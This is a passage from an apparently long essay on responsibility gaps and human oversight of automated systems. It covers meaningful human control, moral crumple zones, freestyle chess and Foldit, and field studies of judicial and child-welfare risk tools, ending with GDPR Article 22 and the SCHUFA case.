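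The fourth premise matters most for human-machine cooperation. Matthias considered a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for rural areas without a senior pathologist. He called having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it the "trivial solution", and dismissed it because anyone who had an expert available would not need the machine. His reason does not hold for most medical programs, which are intended for hospitals full of experts, and cooperative designs pair the program with an expert in just this way. But an expert closes the gap only if she can check the result. If she has one minute and no access to the program's reasons, the fourth premise is true of her as well.

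His lung cancer case also suggests that people retain more control than he allowed. The program's designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 samples, of which 100 are cancerous (these figures are invented). The program misses one cancer and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy samples. It reports cancer 189 times, and nearly half of those reports are wrong. Nobody can predict which patients will get a false alarm, but a health ministry can know the proportion before it buys the program. The ministry can then decide whether to pay for a second test before anyone has surgery.

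Matthias thought such statistics were no use in assigning responsibility, because they do not guarantee that the machine will be right in a given case. That is true when blaming someone for a particular error, but the statistics are very useful for asking the ministry why it skipped the second test. Matthias conceded something similar in a footnote, where he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warning of the dangers.

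### Replies, and four kinds of gap

Later philosophers questioned whether there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is not, because responsibility takes several forms and people can usually find one that fits. Even when nobody had enough control over the outcome to deserve ordinary blame, we can ask those who built and used the system to explain their choices, demand that they put things right, and change the system. This argument is persuasive about the ministry, but less so if nobody has the power to demand the explanation, or if the only person available to give it is a nurse who never understood the program.

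In 2022 Peter Königs made two objections to the idea of a responsibility gap. He first asked when such a gap would occur, since people do not normally escape responsibility by using something unpredictable. Someone who lets off fireworks in a crowded street is not excused by not knowing which way they would fly. Königs also asked why a gap would be so bad. Societies already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and a system that causes fewer accidents might be worth having even if nobody deserves blame for the rest. Matthias's own article describes a Mars rover lost in a sandstorm, for which no one is responsible and everyone shares the cost. Königs's argument is strong where insurance can cover the loss, but weaker if developers take less care because they don't expect to be held accountable, since the gap would then lead to more accidents.

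Part of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" can mean several things. In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps. Matthias had mainly described the one they called the culpability gap. The examples in the table use Matthias's rural clinic.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A patient has needless surgery although everyone took reasonable care |
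| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | The nurse cannot tell the patient why she trusted the result |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to a public forum | The ministry cannot tell parliament why one region has more false alarms |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and act on a duty to prevent harm | The developer assumes the clinic checks results, and the clinic assumes the developer has |

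The distinction makes the problem easier to work on. A readable explanation with each diagnosis might help the nurse, and regional error records would help the ministry, but neither would provide someone to blame for surgery that resulted from an honest mistake. Königs may be right that society can live with that. The gap in active responsibility seems the most dangerous of the four, because it exists before anyone is harmed. It existed at Yakima in early 1986, almost a year before the second overdose there, when the staff relied on AECL's assurance and AECL failed to follow up their report.

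### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had already proposed a way to prevent such gaps, which they based on "meaningful human control". The phrase came from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than a soldier pressing a button when a light came on. They looked for a definition that did not depend on whether a person pressed the button. Like Matthias, they drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons and come from a process that is their own.

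"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018) sets two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

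The lung cancer program could meet the tracking condition in part. Doctors have good reason to fear a missed cancer more than a false alarm, and the designers built that preference in. But suppose the rural clinic stains its slides more darkly than the hospital that supplied the training images, and the program classifies the darker stain as cancer. The unfamiliar stain should lower the program's confidence, and if it doesn't, the program has stopped tracking the doctors' reasons. The developer could fix this by having the program reject slides unlike those it was trained on.

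The nurse who loads the slides does not meet the tracing condition, because she knows how to work the machine but not how often it is wrong. An official at the ministry might meet it if she had studied the error rates, had the power to withdraw the program and knew she would have to defend it. If the ministry had bought the program based on a brochure, nobody there would meet it. A pathologist who signed each report without time to look at the slide would not help meet either condition, so having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human control. Such control also does not require anyone to approve individual results.

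The theory is stricter than a rule that makes the user answerable, and I think it is fairer to the user. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no measure of how closely a system must track people's reasons, which may differ between a patient, a doctor and a ministry with a tight budget. Tracing also identifies someone who could answer for a decision, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that actually calls that person to account.

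### The moral crumple zone

Forums do not always hold to account the person whom tracing responsibility would identify. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that they tend to blame the operator instead, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish wrote after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel, but one of her main cases is much older.

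At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated it. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

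Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described systemic problems and called for better control rooms, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the blame stopped with them. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room that did not adequately represent the state of the plant.

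Headlines and a few quotations are fairly thin evidence of who was finally blamed, and the commission did look beyond the operators. The Therac-25 case also shows that operators do not always take the blame. AECL spent months denying that there had been any overdoses, so it did not need to blame anyone for them, and Hager could later reproduce the fault on demand, which nobody could do with a meltdown. Elish is therefore best read as describing a strong tendency that depends partly on how easily an investigator can uncover the other causes.

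Even so, Elish's argument implies that adding a human operator can make the gap Matthias described harder to see without closing it. The abstract of one of her talks, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, describes the assurance that a "human in the loop" will always let human judgement overrule automation. If that were true, the operator would supply the control that Matthias found missing. But a place in the system does not give the operator the information or time to exercise that control. After an accident, people who want an answer can question the operator and stop there, because somebody appears to have answered for it, whereas without an operator they would have to go to the manufacturer or the owner.

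A plant's owner can apply the tracing condition before an accident by asking what an operator would need to know to prevent a meltdown, then checking whether the control room displays that information. If it does not, the people who designed and approved the control room would be more accountable for a meltdown than the operator.

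## 2005 to 2013: chess teams and the case for human-augmented AI

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a PC running a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the programs protected both players from tactical blunders, which cancelled out his advantage in calculation. A larger experiment in 2005 gave advocates of human-machine cooperation one of their favourite examples.

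### The freestyle tournament

The PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament took place on the website Playchess.com in May and June 2005, with a first prize of $10,000. Entrants could use computers, books, friends or grandmasters, and could play alone or in teams. Each side had 60 minutes for a game plus 15 seconds per move. (The name "freestyle chess" now also refers to an unrelated format with random starting positions, which TechSpot describes.)

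Spectators expected Hydra, a chess supercomputer in Abu Dhabi, to win the Freestyle tournament easily. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that its operators entered two versions and neither reached the quarter-finals. The 16-processor version played without human help and scored 3.5 out of 8 in the main event. The 32-processor version had some human help and scored 4, although the operators had installed it only two days earlier and had not fully tested it.

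A team called ZackS won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point. In the final it beat Vladimir Dobrov, a Russian grandmaster working with another strong player and computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some people suspected that Kasparov was secretly choosing its moves. The team turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, and Steven Cramton, a school soccer coach. Their American ratings were about 1,400 and 1,700. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) notes that some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher.

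The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran commercial chess programs, mainly Shredder and Fritz, on three ordinary computers. They usually considered no more than three moves in each position, chosen from their own experience or because the programs agreed on them. Each man explored different lines, and when one found a promising continuation, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each program evaluated poorly. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games on the site using chess programs.

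In the decisive game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of those games. Their 16th move came from a correspondence game he had found months earlier, and by then they had gained two minutes on the clock while Dobrov used up his time. At move 23, nearly every program ranked a quiet pawn move first. The team moved the queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before advancing his central pawns. The method worked less well in very complicated positions, where they ran out of time to settle their disagreements.

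Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. But about 50 people registered for the qualifier, so one team's unexpected success proves little about amateurs in general. Konstantin Orfenov, another untitled entrant who used an engine, finished 27th. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. In ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), the organisers drew the more conventional conclusion that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

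"Weak human" is also misleading. Stephen and Cramton were weak players unaided, but they were experts in what chess programs get wrong, which a chess rating does not measure. Later events suggest that this expertise was a real skill. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, reported that specialists in computer-assisted chess held off most of the higher-rated favourites in 2006, and Cramton himself later qualified for another final.

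### Folding proteins by hand

Advocates' other favourite example was Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington in which players try to work out the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and the true shape almost always has lower energy than any other. The university's Rosetta software searched for this shape by making random changes and calculating the energy of each result. Foldit players replaced the random part of the search. They pulled the chain around on screen, fixed parts in place, and used Rosetta's routines to refine the details. Lower-energy shapes earned higher scores.

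Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, compared the players with an automated Rosetta procedure on ten proteins with unpublished structures. They reported that the players did better on five and about equally well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its answers were still basically wrong.

The clearest success came on a protein in which two neighbouring strands had to swap places. The best-scoring player's model was 1.4 ångströms from the true structure, while Rosetta's was 4.5 ångströms from it, slightly worse than the starting model. To swap the strands, a player first had to pull the structure apart, which greatly increased its energy. Players kept going because they could see where the change was leading. Rosetta found some partly swapped shapes but discarded them because their energy was too high. Only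 8 per cent of players managed the swap.

The players' advantage was large in only two of the five puzzles they won. In two others, Rosetta's model was slightly closer to the true structure overall, according to the paper's table, so the researchers must have given weight to something else, probably how well the players had buried the parts that avoid water. The comparison also matched the best-scoring solution from a whole community against a single automated procedure. Players struggled when they had to start from an unfolded chain.

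Foldit still produced useful science. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (2011) describes how researchers used a model made by players to solve the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports a later contest in which a team of players built a more accurate structure than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs did. By 2020 the biochemist David Baker, whose laboratory developed Rosetta, was describing Foldit in *Protein designer David Baker* as a game for designing new proteins, though it had begun with predicting the shapes of existing ones. Players still work on existing proteins too, and *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reports that they have improved published structures.

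### Ahuja's case for human-augmented AI

Piyush Ahuja used both examples in *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013), an essay he wrote as a final-year mathematics and computing student at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Its subtitle gives the subject as "Risk, Trust and Accountability in Today's AI Technology". The essay set out unusually clearly an argument that many people were making, though it did not start a school of thought.

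Ahuja began with how funding had shaped AI research. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency gave AI researchers considerable freedom to study intelligence in general. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 put the agency under pressure to fund projects with a clear military purpose, such as autonomous tanks and battle-management systems. Companies closed research laboratories, and young scientists caught what Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, called "the entrepreneur bug". By the end of the 1970s, researchers gained funding and academic respectability by solving narrow problems such as speech recognition. In the 1990s they began defining an intelligent agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to maximise its chances of success. This definition let them work on separate problems without agreeing on what intelligence was, and common sense received little attention. Kasparov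 similarly complained that chess programmers had stopped trying to imitate human thought because brute calculation sold better.

The resulting products worried Ahuja because they seemed more intelligent than they were. An expert system could give wrong answers outside its specialty without any sign of trouble, as MYCIN did when it accepted a male patient's amniocentesis. Ahuja borrowed the idea of a "human window" from the British AI researcher Donald Michie, meaning the range in which a person can follow a program's reasoning. Outside that range, nobody can tell whether the program is working very well or has broken down. Expert systems also looked impartial, although their builders had selected the knowledge that went into them.

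He worried that Siri, which Apple had introduced in 2011, drew its answers from databases users could not see, so they could not know whether it served their interests or some hidden purpose of its makers. He expected convenience to outweigh worries about privacy and security.

He proposed two remedies. The first, which he called a sociological view of intelligence, was to judge a system by how well it performed in social situations and to build social and cultural knowledge into it from the start. The second was human-augmented AI, an idea he traced to Licklider and Engelbart, in which people and machines would have defined responsibilities and each would need the other's permission for some steps. People would supply common sense and inventiveness, machines would supply scale and calculation, and designers would let people see how the machine worked.

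If the first remedy succeeded, it would reduce the need for the second, because machines would acquire some of the common sense that the second relies on people to provide. An assistant built on a language model would probably question an amniocentesis for a male patient today, and to that extent the case for having a person check is weaker.

Ahuja's evidence for human-augmented AI also needs some care. He took the chess story and the Foldit results from a 2012 TED talk by Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir. The Foldit players had won on five of ten puzzles and tied on three, but Ahuja wrote that they beat "supercomputers 50 percent of the time" and tied 30 per cent. He also named Palantir and another company, Opera Solutions, as pioneers of the approach. He argued that commerce had distorted AI research, but he relied heavily on people who were selling the approach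 he recommended.

His third example, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, hardly fits his proposal. Programmers use it to pay people for small tasks that computers cannot yet do, such as recognising faces. Licklider would have called this a humanly extended machine, because the workers fill gaps in somebody else's program and the machine does not help them make decisions of their own.

### From taking part to answering for it

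After the title and abstract, Ahuja's essay does not mention accountability again. It has sections on risk and on trust, and it seems to assume that if people stay involved, someone will be answerable. That conclusion needs several further steps:

1. The person's part in the decision makes a difference, and a record shows what that part was.
2. She understands the machine well enough to recognise when it may be wrong.
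3. She has the time and authority to act on her doubts.
4. She knows beforehand that she may have to justify her decision, and to whom.
5. Someone who can impose consequences actually questions her, at least when a person has been harmed.
6. The people who built, bought and installed the machine answer for what she could not have known or changed.

Ahuja proposes defining responsibilities, which would help with the first step, and making the machine transparent, which would help with the second. His example of the 1960 false alarm, when officers rightly doubted the radar, illustrates the third. He doesn't discuss the last three.

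The chess example is good evidence for the first three steps. Stephen and Cramton were free to overrule their programs at move 23, and they could say why they had. But they had learned to judge those programs over thousands of games, each with a clear result. A doctor may never find out whether the advice she followed was right, and a judge who refuses bail cannot see what the defendant would have done if released. People in those jobs will find the second step much harder.

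The last three steps never came up in the tournament, because a bad move harmed only the team that played it. ZackS was free to conceal its members and methods until the event was over. When ChessBase asked Kasparov whether the team had received outside help, he replied that it did not matter under the rules: "Only the moves they played count." After winning, the team voluntarily published a frank account with annotated games. A patient's family, by contrast, already knows the outcome and wants to find out how the doctor and the program arrived at it.

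Another reason Foldit can work without these steps is that crystallographers can test a model against experimental data before anyone relies on it. Members of a group shared their half-finished structures, and the 2010 paper lists "Foldit players" collectively among its authors, so it may be hard to say who was responsible for a particular model. This does little harm while such testing is possible. A hospital that chose drug doses in the same way would create the problem of many hands.

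### What became of the chess teams

The human contribution to chess shrank quickly. In June 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that a 32-processor computer playing alone had come first among 112 entrants in the main event of the sixth freestyle tournament. About a week later, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that people had done better in the final. A team led by the chess programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won, and the computer came sixth.

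People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use chess programs (engines). Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, explains how in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one game, a well-known opening book covered only castling, which kept White a pawn ahead. Engines of the time also rated castling highly, although Black could then block the position and draw. Edwards instead played a rook move that led to a different endgame, and won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to detect the difference, but a person who understood endgames could work it out.

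By Edwards's account, such wins were still possible until about 2021, when engines based on neural networks became much stronger. He took his title with only two wins, one of them from a clerical error. According to a commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the opponent in that game had entered the wrong move, and the other win came when an opponent withdrew. In the game Edwards most wanted to win, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn, a plan he believed no computer would find, but the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

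The next championship final was even more closely matched. By 27 November 2023 it had produced 55 draws and no wins, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), a thread on a computer-chess forum. One participant in the thread expected that any win would come from an opponent miscopying the engine's move.

These results do not prove that people add nothing. Every team had both a person and an engine, so the draws show only that no team could outplay another, not how a team would do against an engine alone. Perfect play may also lead to a draw, in which case even a valuable contribution could not produce a win. A better test, suggested by one contributor to the LessWrong discussion, would match a player like Edwards against the same engine with a novice entering its moves. Still, if human judgement made much difference at this level, the best players should win at least occasionally.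 The accuracy formula for a person checking a very good machine also suggests that the person adds little.

Chess favours machines more than most decisions do, because the player and the engine have the same information. The player can contribute only better judgement, whereas a doctor may also know something missing from the program's data, such as that the patient has stopped taking his tablets. The doctor can keep that advantage even after the program becomes better at assessing the data it has, although better records would reduce it. Arguments for cooperation based on complementary abilities therefore need regular checking against current machines. Researchers have since measured complementarity directly in other fields.

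The accountability argument for keeping a person involved still applies after she loses her advantage, but chess shows that she can end up only entering the engine's moves while remaining responsible for the result. The ICCF's 2023 rules, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, still state that "players must decide their own moves". A player who follows the engine on every move complies with that rule as long as she makes the final choice, and she bears the loss if she enters the wrong move.

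## 2016 to 2026: human review in courts, public agencies and law

Courts and public agencies that use risk scores leave the final decision to a judge or an official. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or a child to come to harm. Laws and policies treat the person deciding as the safeguard against the program's mistakes. Field studies in Virginia, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania measured what officials did with the scores, and only the Pennsylvania study found good evidence that officials caught errors.

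### Virginia's judges

In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of certain felonies. The legislature wanted to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison, so a low score came with a nonbinding recommendation for an alternative such as probation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the risk scores. In an earlier working paper, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. But these changes did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

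Part of the reason was that judges cared about things the score did not measure. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but courts have long been more lenient with young offenders because they consider them less culpable. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence against the recommendation has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Decision Making*, review this research and report that a defendant's race also predicted when Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations, with black defendants tending to receive longer sentences. Discretion let judges take youth into account, which is defensible, but it also let race influence sentences, which is not. Anyone reviewing a sentence would need the judge's reasons to tell which factor influenced it.

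Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a tentative simulation of what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. In it, sentences were shorter and fewer people were in prison, but reoffending rose slightly. This was close to what the legislature had asked for, so by its standards the judges' discretion made the outcome worse.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Virginia gave its scores to judges across the state, which left researchers without a randomly chosen comparison group. Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to create one. Shortly after an arrest there, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised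 risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner may ignore.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA in every eligible case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number ended in an even digit. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or record. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first year's cases, covering 1,891 people, and found that giving the commissioner the PSA had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

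Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data. Their counts show how often commissioners imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it and when it did not.

| The PSA's recommendation | Cash bail imposed, PSA withheld | Cash bail imposed, PSA provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
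| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

Seeing the recommendation made commissioners stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two shifts roughly cancelled out. Commissioners agreed with the PSA in 76 per cent of cases when they could see it and in 70 per cent when they could not. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate for those who saw the score, which seems to be a slip.) An auditor who looked only at the 76 per cent figure might conclude that commissioners were deferring to the program, when most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

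It is harder to tell whether the decisions were good. A commissioner's mistake is visible if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not if she imposes bail unnecessarily, because nobody knows how the person would have behaved without it.

Random assignment gets round part of the problem. Because chance decided who was in each group, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Some of them received one, which was correct, and the rest had to post bail unnecessarily:

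share who would behave well = share correctly released + share given unnecessary bail

The left side is the same for both groups, so if the PSA raises the share correctly released, it must lower the share given unnecessary bail by the same amount. In the first version of the data, 494 of the 943 people whose cases commissioners decided without the PSA (52.4 per cent) received signature bonds and then committed no new crime. With the PSA, 503 of 948 did (53.1 per cent). The estimated share given unnecessary bail was therefore 0.7 percentage points lower with the PSA, a difference that chance could easily produce.

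Using a more elaborate version of this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change the commissioners' error rate. They also estimated how the PSA would have done by itself. Because the trial never let it decide alone, they could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data, but even in the best case it would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did.

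Whether that makes the commissioners better than the PSA depends on how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other. For missed court dates, the data favoured the commissioners if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent crime, the data favoured them even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits such a crime. The data did not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

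*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which the county received in January 2024. The PSA affected decisions most clearly for people with a new-crime score of 5. When commissioners had the PSA, they gave signature bonds to 45 per cent of these people, compared with 58 per cent when they did not have it. But 28 per cent of people in the PSA group and 27 per cent in the other group committed a new crime, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

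The researchers offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. First, the PSA was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, since people with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Second, bail itself seemed to deter only about 5 per cent of defendants and make no difference to the rest. If that is right, even an attentive commissioner with a perfectly accurate score could have prevented little crime by setting bail.

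Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite more promising earlier research, a 2019 analysis that pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised result deserves more weight, at least for this tool in this county.

Before Dane County had the trial's result, the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. Four years later, the county's justice council heard that the PSA had made no difference to outcomes. Few public bodies test whether such a tool works, but Dane County did, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported the disappointing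 result openly.

### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It searches public records for everyone involved in a call, including records of earlier welfare cases, criminal charges and mental health treatment, and scores the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

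The county later discovered that the tool had been displaying wrong scores. For example, some database queries had returned zero when the true figure was higher. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. They then examined decisions in 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls the county was legally required to investigate.

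The screeners took the tool into account when choosing which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county could not afford more. But among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Screeners also noticed many cases in which the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those who should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. If they had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. For the families at highest risk, screeners were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the tool correctly labelled the case mandatory.

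The corrected score is also a prediction, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The decisions of caseworkers who visited the families are better evidence. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, caseworkers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Screeners did less well when the tool exaggerated the risk. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the cases it wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34 per cent of all the cases it labelled mandatory. The difference is fairly small, and outside the highest scores De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected for exaggerated risk. This matters because an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family. The study shows that people can recover from one kind of machine error in favourable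 conditions, which is a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

### Why the screeners could catch errors

Allegheny's screeners could look at the same records the tool used to calculate its score. If a query wrongly returned zero for a mother's earlier contacts with the welfare system, the screener could open the database and find them. The screener had also just spoken to the caller, who might have described something that wasn't in the records.

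De-Arteaga and colleagues think several other conditions helped. The screeners had time to look at the records and knew how to read them, because they had learned the job before the tool existed. They could disagree with the tool, although for the riskiest cases they needed a supervisor's approval. The tool displayed only a number, without the information behind it. Displaying that information might have exposed the fault by letting a screener spot a false zero, but it might equally have convinced her that she had seen everything important and could skip the original records.

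The researchers based these explanations on their analysis and conversations with county staff, and did not test them. They also wonder whether screeners hired after 2016 would do as well, since those screeners have never worked without a score. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators who had never run a process by hand.

The type of error probably mattered too. This fault corrupted the tool's input data, and the correct data were a few clicks away. If the tool had instead given too much weight to a parent's old drug conviction, the records would have been accurate and the calculation would have worked as designed. The screener would have found nothing to correct unless she already had her own view of how much an old conviction should count.

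Dane County's commissioners had independent information as well, which may help explain why they did better than the PSA alone. But that information did not make the PSA more useful to them. A reviewer can improve on a program only if it provides information she lacks and she knows enough to catch its mistakes.

### nH Predict and the pressure to agree

The officials in these studies could disagree with the program without any obvious penalty, apart from needing a supervisor's approval in Allegheny County. In a dispute over US health insurance, an employer allegedly penalised reviewers who disagreed with a program called nH Predict. The program comes from naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital by comparing her with earlier patients. UnitedHealth runs Medicare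 Advantage plans, the private form of public insurance for older Americans. Under federal rules, a physician or another suitable health professional must review a case before such a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary.

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the companies relied on the nH Predict program in place of doctors' judgement and cut off payment for care that patients still needed. That month the news site STAT reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted, or about four hours for a 17-day stay. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

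The most quoted allegation is that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent. The plaintiffs base this on the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed, and say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, two of every 1,000 people refused care appeal and usually win, and it is not known whether the other 998 were wrongly refused. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90 per cent figure cannot be taken as the program's error rate. The low number of appeals is the more worrying claim, because it would mean that almost nobody outside the company examined these decisions.

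In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise by letting a program, in effect, make them. The ruling did not decide whether UnitedHealth had used the program as they allege.

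If the allegations are true, the company nominally kept a human in the loop while managers judged staff by how closely they matched the program. Skitka's students were in a similar position when they were held accountable for speed instead of accuracy, and they checked no more carefully than students who were not held accountable for anything. The company's performance targets, and what happened to employees who missed them, would be much better evidence of how it judged staff than its training manuals.

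### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

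The word "solely" in Article 22 creates an incentive to add a person. If a bank employee approves each refusal that a program proposes, the bank can argue that the article no longer applies. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that excludes token involvement. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, still expect most systems to fall outside the article because somebody takes part at some point. People would then keep their right to obtain their personal data under the GDPR, contrary to the paper's claim that they lose their right of access. But they may lose the right to an explanation of the program's logic, which the GDPR guarantees only for automated decisions.

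The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

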